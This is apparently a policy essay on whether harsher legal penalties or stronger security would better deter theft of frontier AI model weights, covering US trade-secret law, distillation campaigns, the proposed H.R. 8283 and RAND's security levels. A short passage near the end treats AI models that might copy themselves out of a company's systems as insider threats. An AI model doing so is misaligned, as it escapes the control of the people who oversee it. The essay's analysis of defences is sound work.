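# Would stronger legal remedies deter the theft of frontier AI model weights?

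## Model weights, the people who might steal them and the laws that apply

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and they hold almost everything the model has learned. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more to produce the weights. The weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who can read the files can copy them. Most leading American developers therefore keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet.

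Legislators, companies and researchers disagree about whether stronger legal remedies would deter the theft of model weights. Some want longer prison terms, larger damages and sanctions on foreign firms that profit from theft. Others think the law can do little against the most capable thieves, and want developers to make the weights harder to steal before anyone changes the penalties. Some critics also expect harsher penalties to cause harm, for instance to employees who want to change jobs.

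### What a copy is worth

A language model produces an answer by turning the user's text into numbers and using its weights in a long series of calculations on them. The code for those calculations is fairly short, and much of what goes into it is public knowledge. Most of the money spent on a model goes into producing the weights. One trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing.

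*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval of frontier models, treats having a model's weights as functionally equivalent to having trained it, without the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, is more careful. In a passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), it says that a thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost.

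To use stolen weights, a thief also needs software that matches the model's design, engineers who can make it work without the owner's internal tools, and enough specialised chips to hold the model in memory, with more chips for each additional group of users. A large technology company has all of these, but an employee who copies the weights onto a drive has almost none of them and would have to sell the copy or take it to an employer that has them.

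The need for chips also gives governments some control over what a foreign thief can do with a copy. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, the former White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan called for much more aggressive enforcement against chip smuggling (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). He was discussing China's efforts to catch up in general, but a chip shortage would also limit how many people a stolen model could serve.

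A stolen copy also becomes outdated as the owner trains newer models. At the time of the theft, however, a well-equipped thief has roughly what the owner has, except for the customers and the know-how to build the next model.

### Theft, distillation and leaks

Weight theft means copying a developer's secret weights without permission, whether by breaking into the network, abusing a position inside the company or getting physical access to the machines. In the United States, trade secret law is the main legal protection for weights. *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, Villasenor's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee, sets out the federal definition. Almost any technical or commercial information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. What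 courts accept as reasonable measures is disputed. *Protecting Our Edge*, Mohr's (2025) testimony for the software industry at the same hearing, names model weights among the things that can qualify.

Nobody at the company can say what most of the individual numbers do. Villasenor argued that a firm can still own a secret it does not understand, because the statutory test depends on what outsiders know and the owner's knowledge is not part of it. His example was an algorithm that an AI system had developed by adapting itself, and the reasoning seems to fit weights at least as well. It does not help developers of "open" models, who publish their weights, because those files are no longer secret.

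In trade secret law, misappropriation is acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means, or while knowing that someone obtained it improperly.

Distillation is a different act from stealing weights, although politicians often call it theft as well. The distiller never sees the weights and instead trains a new model that imitates some of the original's behaviour. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood described Chinese developers doing this to American models by opening fraudulent accounts, asking a model huge numbers of questions, and training their own model on the answers. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts a report by Anthropic that three Chinese laboratories had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

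Sokhansanj argues that existing trade-secret law is very unlikely to cover distillation, because anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers, which makes them hard to describe as secret. He allowed that the case would differ if distillers were obtaining a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July 2026 he saw no evidence of that. Two months later, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of using attacks designed to extract hidden reasoning, among other techniques, according to dpa-AFX's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026). China called the allegations groundless. If the agencies are right and the attacks worked, the legal line between distillation and trade-secret theft is less clear than Sokhansanj suggested, although distillation still does not involve copying the weights.

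Weights can leak by accident, with no thief at the start, when someone at the company puts the files on an open server or sends them to the wrong recipient. Later users may still be liable. Mohr points out that state trade-secret law also forbids people from using or disclosing a secret they know came to light by accident or mistake.

### Insiders, competitors and intelligence services

Insiders are employees and contractors whose work brings them close to the weights. They may be motivated by money, a better job elsewhere, a grievance, loyalty to another country or pressure from it. AI adds another motive, the belief that powerful models should be public. Insiders usually live in the same country as the company, within reach of its police and courts. If caught, they could lose their freedom, a very well-paid career, their savings and, if they are foreign nationals, often the right to stay.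 According to Villasenor, an engineer may take general skill and experience to a rival, but not the employer's algorithms. A file of weights is clearly something an engineer may not take, so its theft is an easier case than most disputes over departing staff.

Foreign competitors want to save time and money. The US agencies that issued the September 2026 accusation estimated, in dpa-AFX's summary, that distillation could save Chinese firms billions of dollars in training and research. The same motive would apply more strongly to stealing the weights themselves, although the agencies did not accuse the six companies of doing so. Such a company is based outside US jurisdiction, so what it can lose depends on its American sales, its foreign investors, its supplies of chips and software from abroad, and its executives' ability to travel. A firm that sells only at home and buys its hardware through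 intermediaries has little at stake compared with a large exporter.

State intelligence services steal for military and economic advantage and can spend years on one target. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the July 2026 hearing that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies, Defense One reported. In a letter to AI companies dated 30 April 2026, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) likewise called weights an especially valuable target for the Chinese Communist Party and asked each company whether it could robustly secure them. The officers who run such operations work from their own country under their government's protection. An indictment may stop them from travelling abroad. The service risks exposure of its methods and some diplomatic trouble, but it has presumably accepted those risks. Defense One also reported that the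 White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research.

One operation can involve several of these actors, as when an intelligence service recruits an employee and passes the stolen files to a national company. Mohr cited Leon Ding, a former Google employee. Prosecutors had by then charged him with stealing trade secrets for the Chinese government while working for two Chinese technology firms. In such an operation, the insider is the only participant a US court can readily jail and is often the easiest for the others to replace.

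### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening consequences such as prison, a damages award or a place on a sanctions list. In deterrence by denial, people are discouraged because the act is unlikely to succeed. For example, a developer can let very few people access the weights, or limit how much data can leave the servers in a day.

A rough inequality shows where each of them acts. A thief who weighs only expected gains and losses will try if

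*q* × *V* > *K* + *p* × *C*

Here *q* is the chance of getting away with a usable copy, *V* is what the copy is worth to the thief, *K* is the resources the attempt takes, *p* is the chance of punishment and *C* is how bad the punishment would be for the thief. Longer sentences and larger damages awards raise *C*, and better detective work raises *p*. Security lowers *q* and raises *K*, and good logs may also raise *p*. Some legal measures lower *V*. For example, a company gains less from stealing a model if it cannot sell the resulting products abroad.

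If thieves reason at all like this, which is open to doubt, a heavier penalty changes little where the chance of punishment is near zero, because *p* multiplies *C*. *C* also depends on the thief, so the same 15-year maximum can be ruinous for an engineer in San Francisco and close to meaningless for an officer in Beijing. Denial depends far less on who the thief is or where he lives, but *Certified Safe*, drawing on the RAND research, warns that even large investments in security may fail against the best-resourced states.

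### The laws already in force

US penalties for stealing trade secrets are already fairly high. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section, 18 USC 1831, covers the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, an entity it controls or its agent. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years, according to a copy of the Code last checked on 29 June 2026. The companion offence in section 1832 does not require a link to a foreign government. Prosecutors must show that the thief intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. Both sections also cover attempts, conspiracies, and knowingly receiving or possessing a stolen secret.

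The table gives the maximum penalties. For the criminal laws they apply to each offence, and a thief may commit several.

| Law | Bearing on weight theft | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Espionage Act, 18 USC 1831 | Theft to benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years; $5 million | $10 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater |
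| Economic Espionage Act, 18 USC 1832 | Theft for anyone else's economic benefit | 10 years; $250,000 or twice the gain or loss | $5 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 USC 1030 | Breaking into a computer to obtain information | 5 years if for gain or if the information is worth over $5,000, otherwise 1 year; 10 years after an earlier conviction under the Act; a fine | A fine under the general federal rules |
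| Export Control Reform Act, 50 USC 4819 | Wilfully sending controlled technology abroad without a licence | 20 years; $1 million | $1 million; loss of export privileges |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 USC 1836 | Civil suit by the owner | No prison; compensation, plus up to twice as much again for wilful and malicious theft; injunction | The same |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) | Sanctions on foreign persons who commit or benefit from significant trade-secret theft | Frozen assets; ban on entry | At least five sanctions from a statutory list |
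| Section 337 of the Tariff Act, 19 USC 1337 | Unfair methods of competition in imported goods | Exclusion of the goods from the US; civil penalties for breaking an order | The same |

Section 1832 provides only that an individual faces a fine "under this title". The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2013) explains that this means up to $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater. It applies the same doubling rule to section 1831, so the fine under that section can exceed $5 million.

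The maximum criminal fine for an organisation grows with the cost of training, because Congress defined the value of the secret to include the research and other costs that the thief avoided. If a company would have had to spend $300 million to produce the weights itself, the maximum fine is at least $900 million. However, a court might not be able to collect it from a company in another country.

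The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, fits an outside intruder better than an insider. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), Sokhansanj explains, a person violates the Act by entering parts of a system that are closed to them. Opening permitted parts for a bad purpose is not enough. On that reading, an engineer whose job includes opening the weights probably does not violate the Act by copying them for a rival, though the copying is still trade-secret theft. The U.S. Code provides 10 years for a first offence, and 20 for a repeat, when a hacker obtains information that the government has formally marked for protection for reasons of national defence or foreign relations. That clause covers a private company's weights only if the government has marked them this way.

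Export-control law carries the longest prison term in the table, but it applies only to weights that its rules cover. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for these violations, the government can also impose a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction without proving wilfulness. The $300,000 figure rises each year with inflation, and Stony Brook University listed it as $308,901 for 2021/22.

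Mohr notes that the Economic Espionage Act applies if any part of the illegal activity takes place in the United States, which would include an intrusion into servers there. Prosecutors could therefore charge someone who broke in from abroad, but they might never be able to arrest the defendant.

In Britain, obtaining or disclosing a trade secret for a foreign power carries up to 14 years in prison under the National Security Act 2023. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 requires member states to provide civil remedies such as injunctions and damages, but leaves criminal penalties to each country.

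### No confirmed theft so far

No publicly known case has yet tested these laws on stolen frontier weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light between then and early October 2026.

The allegations made public since then involve related conduct but not the theft of weights. The accusations of September 2026 concern distillation. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports a criminal case in which federal prosecutors allege that a former engineer on OpenAI's product team hid a recording device behind the television in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology. If the charge is true, it shows that an insider was willing to take a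 serious legal risk for AI secrets, though the secrets were conversations rather than weights.

The silence is hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody has succeeded. A competent intruder may also have copied a model without the owner noticing, or a company may have noticed and told only the government to avoid embarrassment in front of customers and investors. There is less need for new law if existing penalties and security have kept everyone out. But if thieves have gone undetected, they have faced no chance of punishment, and a longer maximum sentence would not have deterred them.

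There is no count of thefts to set against a count of convictions, so nobody can estimate a weight thief's odds of being convicted, and no court has passed a sentence that might deter others. Anyone making claims about deterrence has to draw on thefts of other technology, such as source code, industrial processes and the military aircraft data that US officials say China has taken. The comparison is useful, but it probably makes the law look more effective than it would be against weight theft. A company that steals an engine design must build factories before it profits, which gives the owner time to sue, prosecutors time to bring charges and customs officers time to watch the ports, whereas a thief who already owns the chips can be running stolen weights within days.

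## The case for harsher penalties

Supporters of harsher penalties think foreign companies take American AI technology because they lose very little by doing so. They usually argue this about distillation, which they have evidence of, but parts of the argument also apply to the theft of weights.

The best-known supporters of harsher penalties are in Congress. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, called model extraction "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion", according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The same report says the House Select Committee on China, chaired by his co-sponsor John Moolenaar, wants the Commerce Department to treat extraction as industrial espionage, with penalties severe enough to deter it. The committee also wants officials to refer cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution,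 and to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology.

### Making theft cost more than it yields

The argument assumes that companies weigh costs against gains. FDD Action, an advocacy group that lobbies for a more forceful foreign policy, says in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would make attacks "cost more than they yield". In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), a lawyer at the Law Reform Institute argues that Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from distillation and lose almost nothing, and that only the US government can change this. The government can also impose sanctions without arresting anyone or winning a trial, so the chance of punishing a foreign company could be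 much higher than the chance of jailing its staff.

The penalty must then threaten something the company needs. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on China, concludes that America and its allies still control chokepoints that will determine how far Chinese AI can go. It found that China buys large volumes of advanced chips lawfully and smuggles others. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, makes a similar point, citing reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centres abroad. An Entity List designation would threaten the lawful part of this supply, and financial sanctions would also disrupt payments, hosting and licensing. The same supplies matter at least as much to a company that wants to run stolen weights.

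Supporters say less about insiders, although Mahmood's testimony mentioned ordinary theft and espionage alongside distillation. It is easy to argue for punishing employees, since they have careers and liberty to lose. But they already face up to 15 years in prison, and anyone who wants a longer maximum has to explain why an engineer willing to risk 15 years would not risk 20 or 25.

Supporters also argue that current penalties are small compared with the value of what is stolen. This can be true of fines for individuals. The basic maximum for economic espionage is $5 million, less than 2 per cent of the cost of a model that took $300 million to train, although an alternative rule based on gain or loss can raise it. The argument is weaker on paper for companies, because their maximum fine already rises with the cost of training. Supporters have a stronger argument that a foreign company may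 never pay the fine.

An earlier article in Just Security based the case for government action on national security rather than the companies' losses. The concern was that capabilities taken from American models would reach the Chinese military and intelligence services. If that concern is right, a penalty based on the developer's losses would be too low even if the government collected all of it.

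The last argument is for public naming. Officials often base sanctions on classified evidence, so outsiders have little information to act on. A public finding would let a customer drop a supplier or an allied government investigate middlemen on its territory. Just Security treats a public list of names as a form of accountability even if no sanctions follow.

### What H.R. 8283 would do

Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. The bill targets "entities of concern", which include companies based in or controlled from China or Russia, and any other foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack. It would not cover an American employee who stole from an American laboratory.

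The government would first have 180 days to assess who has carried out such attacks, who has sold the false accounts that make them possible, and which foreign government agencies, if any, helped. It would also have to estimate the number of attempts over two years and examine the economic and security consequences. It would then have 30 days to report to Congress, with updates each year for three years. Developers could give the government information in confidence but would not be required to.

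Officials would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of people and organisations they had found to have conducted or directed attacks in the past year. The list could stay online for up to five years. Officials could not publish a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission, which might leave some entries with little supporting evidence.

The third provision would require the interagency committee that manages the Entity List to vote, within 210 days of the bill becoming law, on whether to add certain attackers and their majority-owned affiliates. The required vote covers only attackers identified in the routine monitoring that follows the first assessment. That monitoring covers only later attacks, so a company that appeared in the first assessment and then stopped its attacks would not face a required vote. This may be a drafting slip, since IAPS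 and Just Security both describe the vote as covering the companies identified in the assessment. Being named without a required vote could also work as a warning, and the Commerce Department could still use its existing powers to list the company.

Finally, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to freeze an attacker's American property and forbid Americans to deal with the attacker. This power would cover attackers identified in the first assessment and in later ones. The bill creates no new crime of model theft, so the engineers who extracted the model would face no new charge. Its criminal penalties are the existing ones for breaking sanctions, which could apply to an American cloud company that served a sanctioned laboratory.

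The president would not have to use this power. An article in Just Security defends this discretion, arguing that a president can hold sanctions back while bargaining and drop the threat if a laboratory stops. That is reasonable, but the threat works only if the laboratory believes the president might act. The same article concedes that the record of weak American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft is "a fair warning".

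In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would cost $35 million between 2026 and 2031 and expects that "very few additional people and entities would be affected". The office was estimating the bill's effect on the budget, not on deterrence. A few designations might be enough to deter theft if they hit the companies best able to use a stolen model, but supporters can't count on the bill to produce many punishments.

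### The bill's progress, and other proposals

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 after a session on 22 April 2026, at which it adopted a technical amendment moving the main duties from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The vote shows broad support for acting against Chinese distillation, but it is little guide to support for longer prison terms, because the bill contains none.

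In June, Huizenga tried to add almost the same text to a larger bill. He filed his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) with the committee that decides which amendments the House may debate. The filing identifies the larger bill only by its print number. Just Security had reported earlier that the proposal might become part of the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes nearly every year.

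H.R. 8283 does not appear to have become law by mid-November 2026. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). Two days later, a former congressman objected in Townhall to three technology proposals being considered for the defence bill (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). H.R. 8283 was not among the three, which all concerned chips and chipmaking equipment.

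Other bills that supporters group with it would do different things:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to countries of concern.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to align their restrictions on chipmaking with American ones, and the Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control access to chips through the cloud.
- The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report export violations, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*.
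- The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two representatives introduced on 22 October, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports.

None of these bills, as their supporters describe them, would lengthen the sentence for copying weights. The chip bills could make stolen weights less useful, though. The whistleblower rewards would make chip smugglers more likely to be punished, without changing how severe the punishment is.

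### Does the bill cover weight theft?

The title of H.R. 8283 refers to model theft, but the bill's central definition probably leaves out the copying of weights. It defines a model extraction attack as the "unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" to replicate the model or to build or improve another. The definition applies only "where such querying" gets round access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that forbid using the model's outputs for this purpose. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume, timing and pattern of the queries.

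An engineer who copies a weights file to a drive does not query the model, and neither does an intruder who downloads the file from a server.

A broader reading is possible. The bill's opening findings list weights among the things attackers acquire, and its definition of a closed-source model refers to weights that the owner keeps private. The phrase "such querying" also appears with no earlier mention of querying, so the drafters may have meant to cover more. WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms* presents the bill as a response to the copying of weights and architectures, though Huizenga calls the practice "extraction, or distillation". An official who wanted to list a weight thief could cite all this. A company fighting the listing would reply that the findings do not change the definition, and the present wording seems to favor the company.

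On the narrower reading, the public list could include a company that questioned Claude through thousands of false accounts but not one that bought the weights from an employee. This gap matters less because the Economic Espionage Act and PAIPA sanctions can already be used against people who steal weights as trade secrets. IAPS wants Congress to deem the attackers identified under H.R. 8283 to have engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft, which would help make PAIPA sanctions available against distillers, though the government doesn't need such a provision for weight theft.

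For weight theft, H.R. 8283 could therefore add at most a duty to investigate and a public list to powers that mostly exist already. Congress could secure even those two measures by including the copying of weights in the definition.

### What the government has done so far

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on the distillation of American models. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. Just Security reports that the government promised in the memorandum to share information with developers, help them coordinate, develop defensive practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's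 *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

The memorandum imposed no penalty. IAPS objected that it did not specify which legal powers the government would use, and recommended considering both the Entity List and PAIPA. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

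The FBI is part of the Justice Department, so the accusation gives some idea of how federal law enforcement sees the problem. Yet the three immediate actions the agencies recommended are all defensive. They advised developers to detect suspicious use, subtly alter answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another.

Moonshot's case suggests that naming a company may achieve little by itself. On 24 April, Just Security reports, the State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about alleged extraction by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Because Anthropic introduced Fable 5 only in June, the accusation, if true, means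 that Moonshot carried on after Washington had complained about it by name to Beijing and other governments. Supporters of sanctions can fairly answer that the complaint carried no penalty, so it remains unclear whether a sanction would have worked.

### The facts this case needs

Sanctions can deter a company from stealing weights only if the company depends on customers, chips or finance that the United States and its allies can cut off and that it cannot quickly replace. Even then, sanctions may not deter a company that acts on orders from its government, because it may have no choice or may expect the government to cover its losses.

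The United States also has to identify those responsible. A large distillation campaign sends millions of requests through the victim's own systems, where investigators can look for patterns. Someone who copies weights may leave only a brief trace, and a buyer can then run the model on private servers without contacting the owner's systems. The government's success in identifying distillers is therefore weak evidence that it could identify the users of stolen weights.

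Presidents must be willing to act once they know, even when they want something else from China. IAPS expected chip export controls to be on the agenda for President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, and a president bargaining over those controls may not want to sanction a leading Chinese company.

The case for harsher penalties for insiders depends on how employees think about risk. Longer sentences would deter more of them only if they know roughly what the penalties are, think they might get caught, and would be put off by a longer sentence when the current one was not enough.

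## The case for putting security first

Supporters of putting security first begin by arguing that foreign intelligence officers have little to fear from longer American prison sentences. A developer can strengthen its defences against these officers without waiting for any of them to be arrested.

An intelligence service also needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, a developer that faces 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of losing its weights at least once. Police who later catch the thief cannot recover the weights, because whoever holds them can keep any number of copies abroad. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Running a stolen copy is also cheap. On RAND's figures, the $78 million that GPT-4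 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a finished model.

Many national security experts told the RAND researchers that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A government can respond to a secret operation through diplomatic or intelligence channels, but it is unlikely to bring a prosecution that other thieves would hear about.

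*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* cites the F-35 fighter as a precedent. It reports that the United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone, and that China still stole many of the plans. Severe penalties for espionage did not prevent the theft. Neither did the government's strong interest in protecting the designs, so the example also counts against putting too much faith in security.

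### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of security

Developers and researchers now often describe the protection of weights in terms from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time, money and access behind a single operation, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the matching class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, which the table condenses.

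| Class and level | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation, at most | What a system at this level should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Likely amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Likely most such attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has much less money and skill but more access | Likely both syndicates and insiders |
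| 4 | Leading intelligence services and state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state support | Likely most such operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Plausibly most such operations |

To decide what each level requires, the researchers listed 38 ways of getting at weights and asked experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. They then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which an attacker might make it necessary. A developer needs two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

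Attackers in the higher classes are generally harder to arrest. American police can arrest most insiders and some class 3 criminals, but hardly any of the people who run class 4 and 5 operations. The top states can carry out more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but only a handful of class 5 ones. If a developer reached security level 4, a foreign intelligence service would therefore have to use one of its few class 5 operations or look elsewhere. That could discourage some thefts even though the defence is imperfect. The effect may be smaller than the budgets suggest, because states reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for, as RAND points out.

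The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top ones. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. If the second group is right, spending on level 5 would do little to stop the strongest attackers, although it might still stop everyone else.

### The time and cost of the higher levels

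In 2024 RAND researchers judged that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Later work comes closer to a plan for reaching it.

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make level 5 available to developers by 2028 or 2029, and to let a developer put it into operation within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on work that has to start years earlier, such as building shielded facilities and persuading chipmakers to add security features. The weights would sit in enclosures with no connection to outside networks, and a physical limit on outgoing data would protect them even if other defences failed.

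Other researchers are working on parts of the problem:

- *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to move from level 3 towards level 4. The aim is to stretch the time a thief needs to copy weights unnoticed from minutes or hours to days or years, which would also give the developer longer to catch the thief.
- In RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, researchers argue that developers could use proven technology to build very secure sites for running finished models today. Limited connections and fixed software would restrict what the sites could do, so the researchers recommend them for national security, emergency response and trials.

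Neither would yet let a company serve a frontier model to the public with level 5 protection. Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 RAND study, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights.

The financial cost is hard to estimate, partly because developers cannot yet buy everything level 5 requires. RAND's researchers expected cost and effort to rise significantly with each level, and thought some of the work might take years.

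Developers still have much to do on security. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving solidly into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. The speaker acknowledged that none of this was public. If the guess is still roughly right, most laboratories are only now building defences against insiders and organised criminals.

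### What developers promise

Anthropic has published a detailed security policy. In May 2025 it activated a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for some of its models. Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic assessed the security part of ASL-3 by asking whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers", a test that did not cover foreign intelligence services.

Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it had put ASL-3 in place with a reasonable burden on its operations. It warned that the stronger safeguards it had planned for later models might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action", citing RAND's assessment of level 5 as an example. It then separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

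Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps that separation. The company recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. For the first kind, it plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it promises ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers and comprehensive logs of its AI development. It will not commit unconditionally to SL4, because it fears that rivals with weaker protections would pull ahead. Some further commitments apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

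In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that a company should at least try to do what it says everyone should have to do. Thezvi argued that anything less would presumably be insufficient by Anthropic's own reasoning. The objection is fair as far as safety goes, but it doesn't remove the commercial problem that a developer pays for its own security while many of the benefits go to other people.

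Even the recommended level may be too low. Anthropic wants developers to show that theft, even by groups that top-tier states support, will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. RAND designed level 4 to withstand standard operations by such states, and a model that automates AI research seems likely to attract a top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues cite a laboratory being close to fully automated AI research as a main reason to have level 5.

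Anthropic is one of several companies with a published policy. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. A developer can therefore often weaken a promise without breaking any law.

### Slower research and trusted insiders

Critics of putting security first can reply that the strongest protection would arrive late and slow research in the meantime. RAND's experts argued most about the measures in security levels 4 and 5 that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their limits on moving weights between buildings could make training one model across several sites infeasible. Recruitment might also suffer. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that if top engineers were asked to live in rural North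 Dakota, they would join a startup instead.

Nevo answered in the same article that level 5 would not require a whole company to work in a sealed facility. Most laboratory staff do not need to read the full weights directly, so the strictest rules would fall on small groups. This argument is persuasive for weights, which a developer can keep in a few places, but less so for research ideas, which spread through conversations and documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more with productivity when protecting those ideas, and a state that cannot copy a model may try to steal the methods behind it.

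Insiders are harder to guard against, because someone has to maintain the systems that hold the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or impractical. The Task Force's draft has five grades of staff vetting and requires two people to approve critical operations, so that a dishonest employee would usually need an accomplice. Its drafters are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough. Government checks can take months or years, and many could be impossible to complete because nearly half of top AI researchers come originally from China, by one count that AI Frontiers cites.

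Anthropic thinks controls on models able to automate research should bind even the chief executive. Most companies would find this difficult to enforce, since the people who run the controls usually report to the chief executive.

Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models that might copy themselves out of a company's systems as insider threats. It is not obvious how criminal penalties could deter a model, but many of the defences against spies would also contain it.

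### Can the law cover the gap?

If level 5 is unavailable until at least 2028, developers face several years in which a determined state might be able to steal their weights. Longer prison sentences are poorly suited to protecting the weights during those years, because the thieves that only level 5 would stop are mostly beyond the reach of American courts. Whether indicting state hackers has ever restrained their governments is disputed. The thieves whom the courts can reach are mostly insiders and companies, which level 3 is already supposed to stop.

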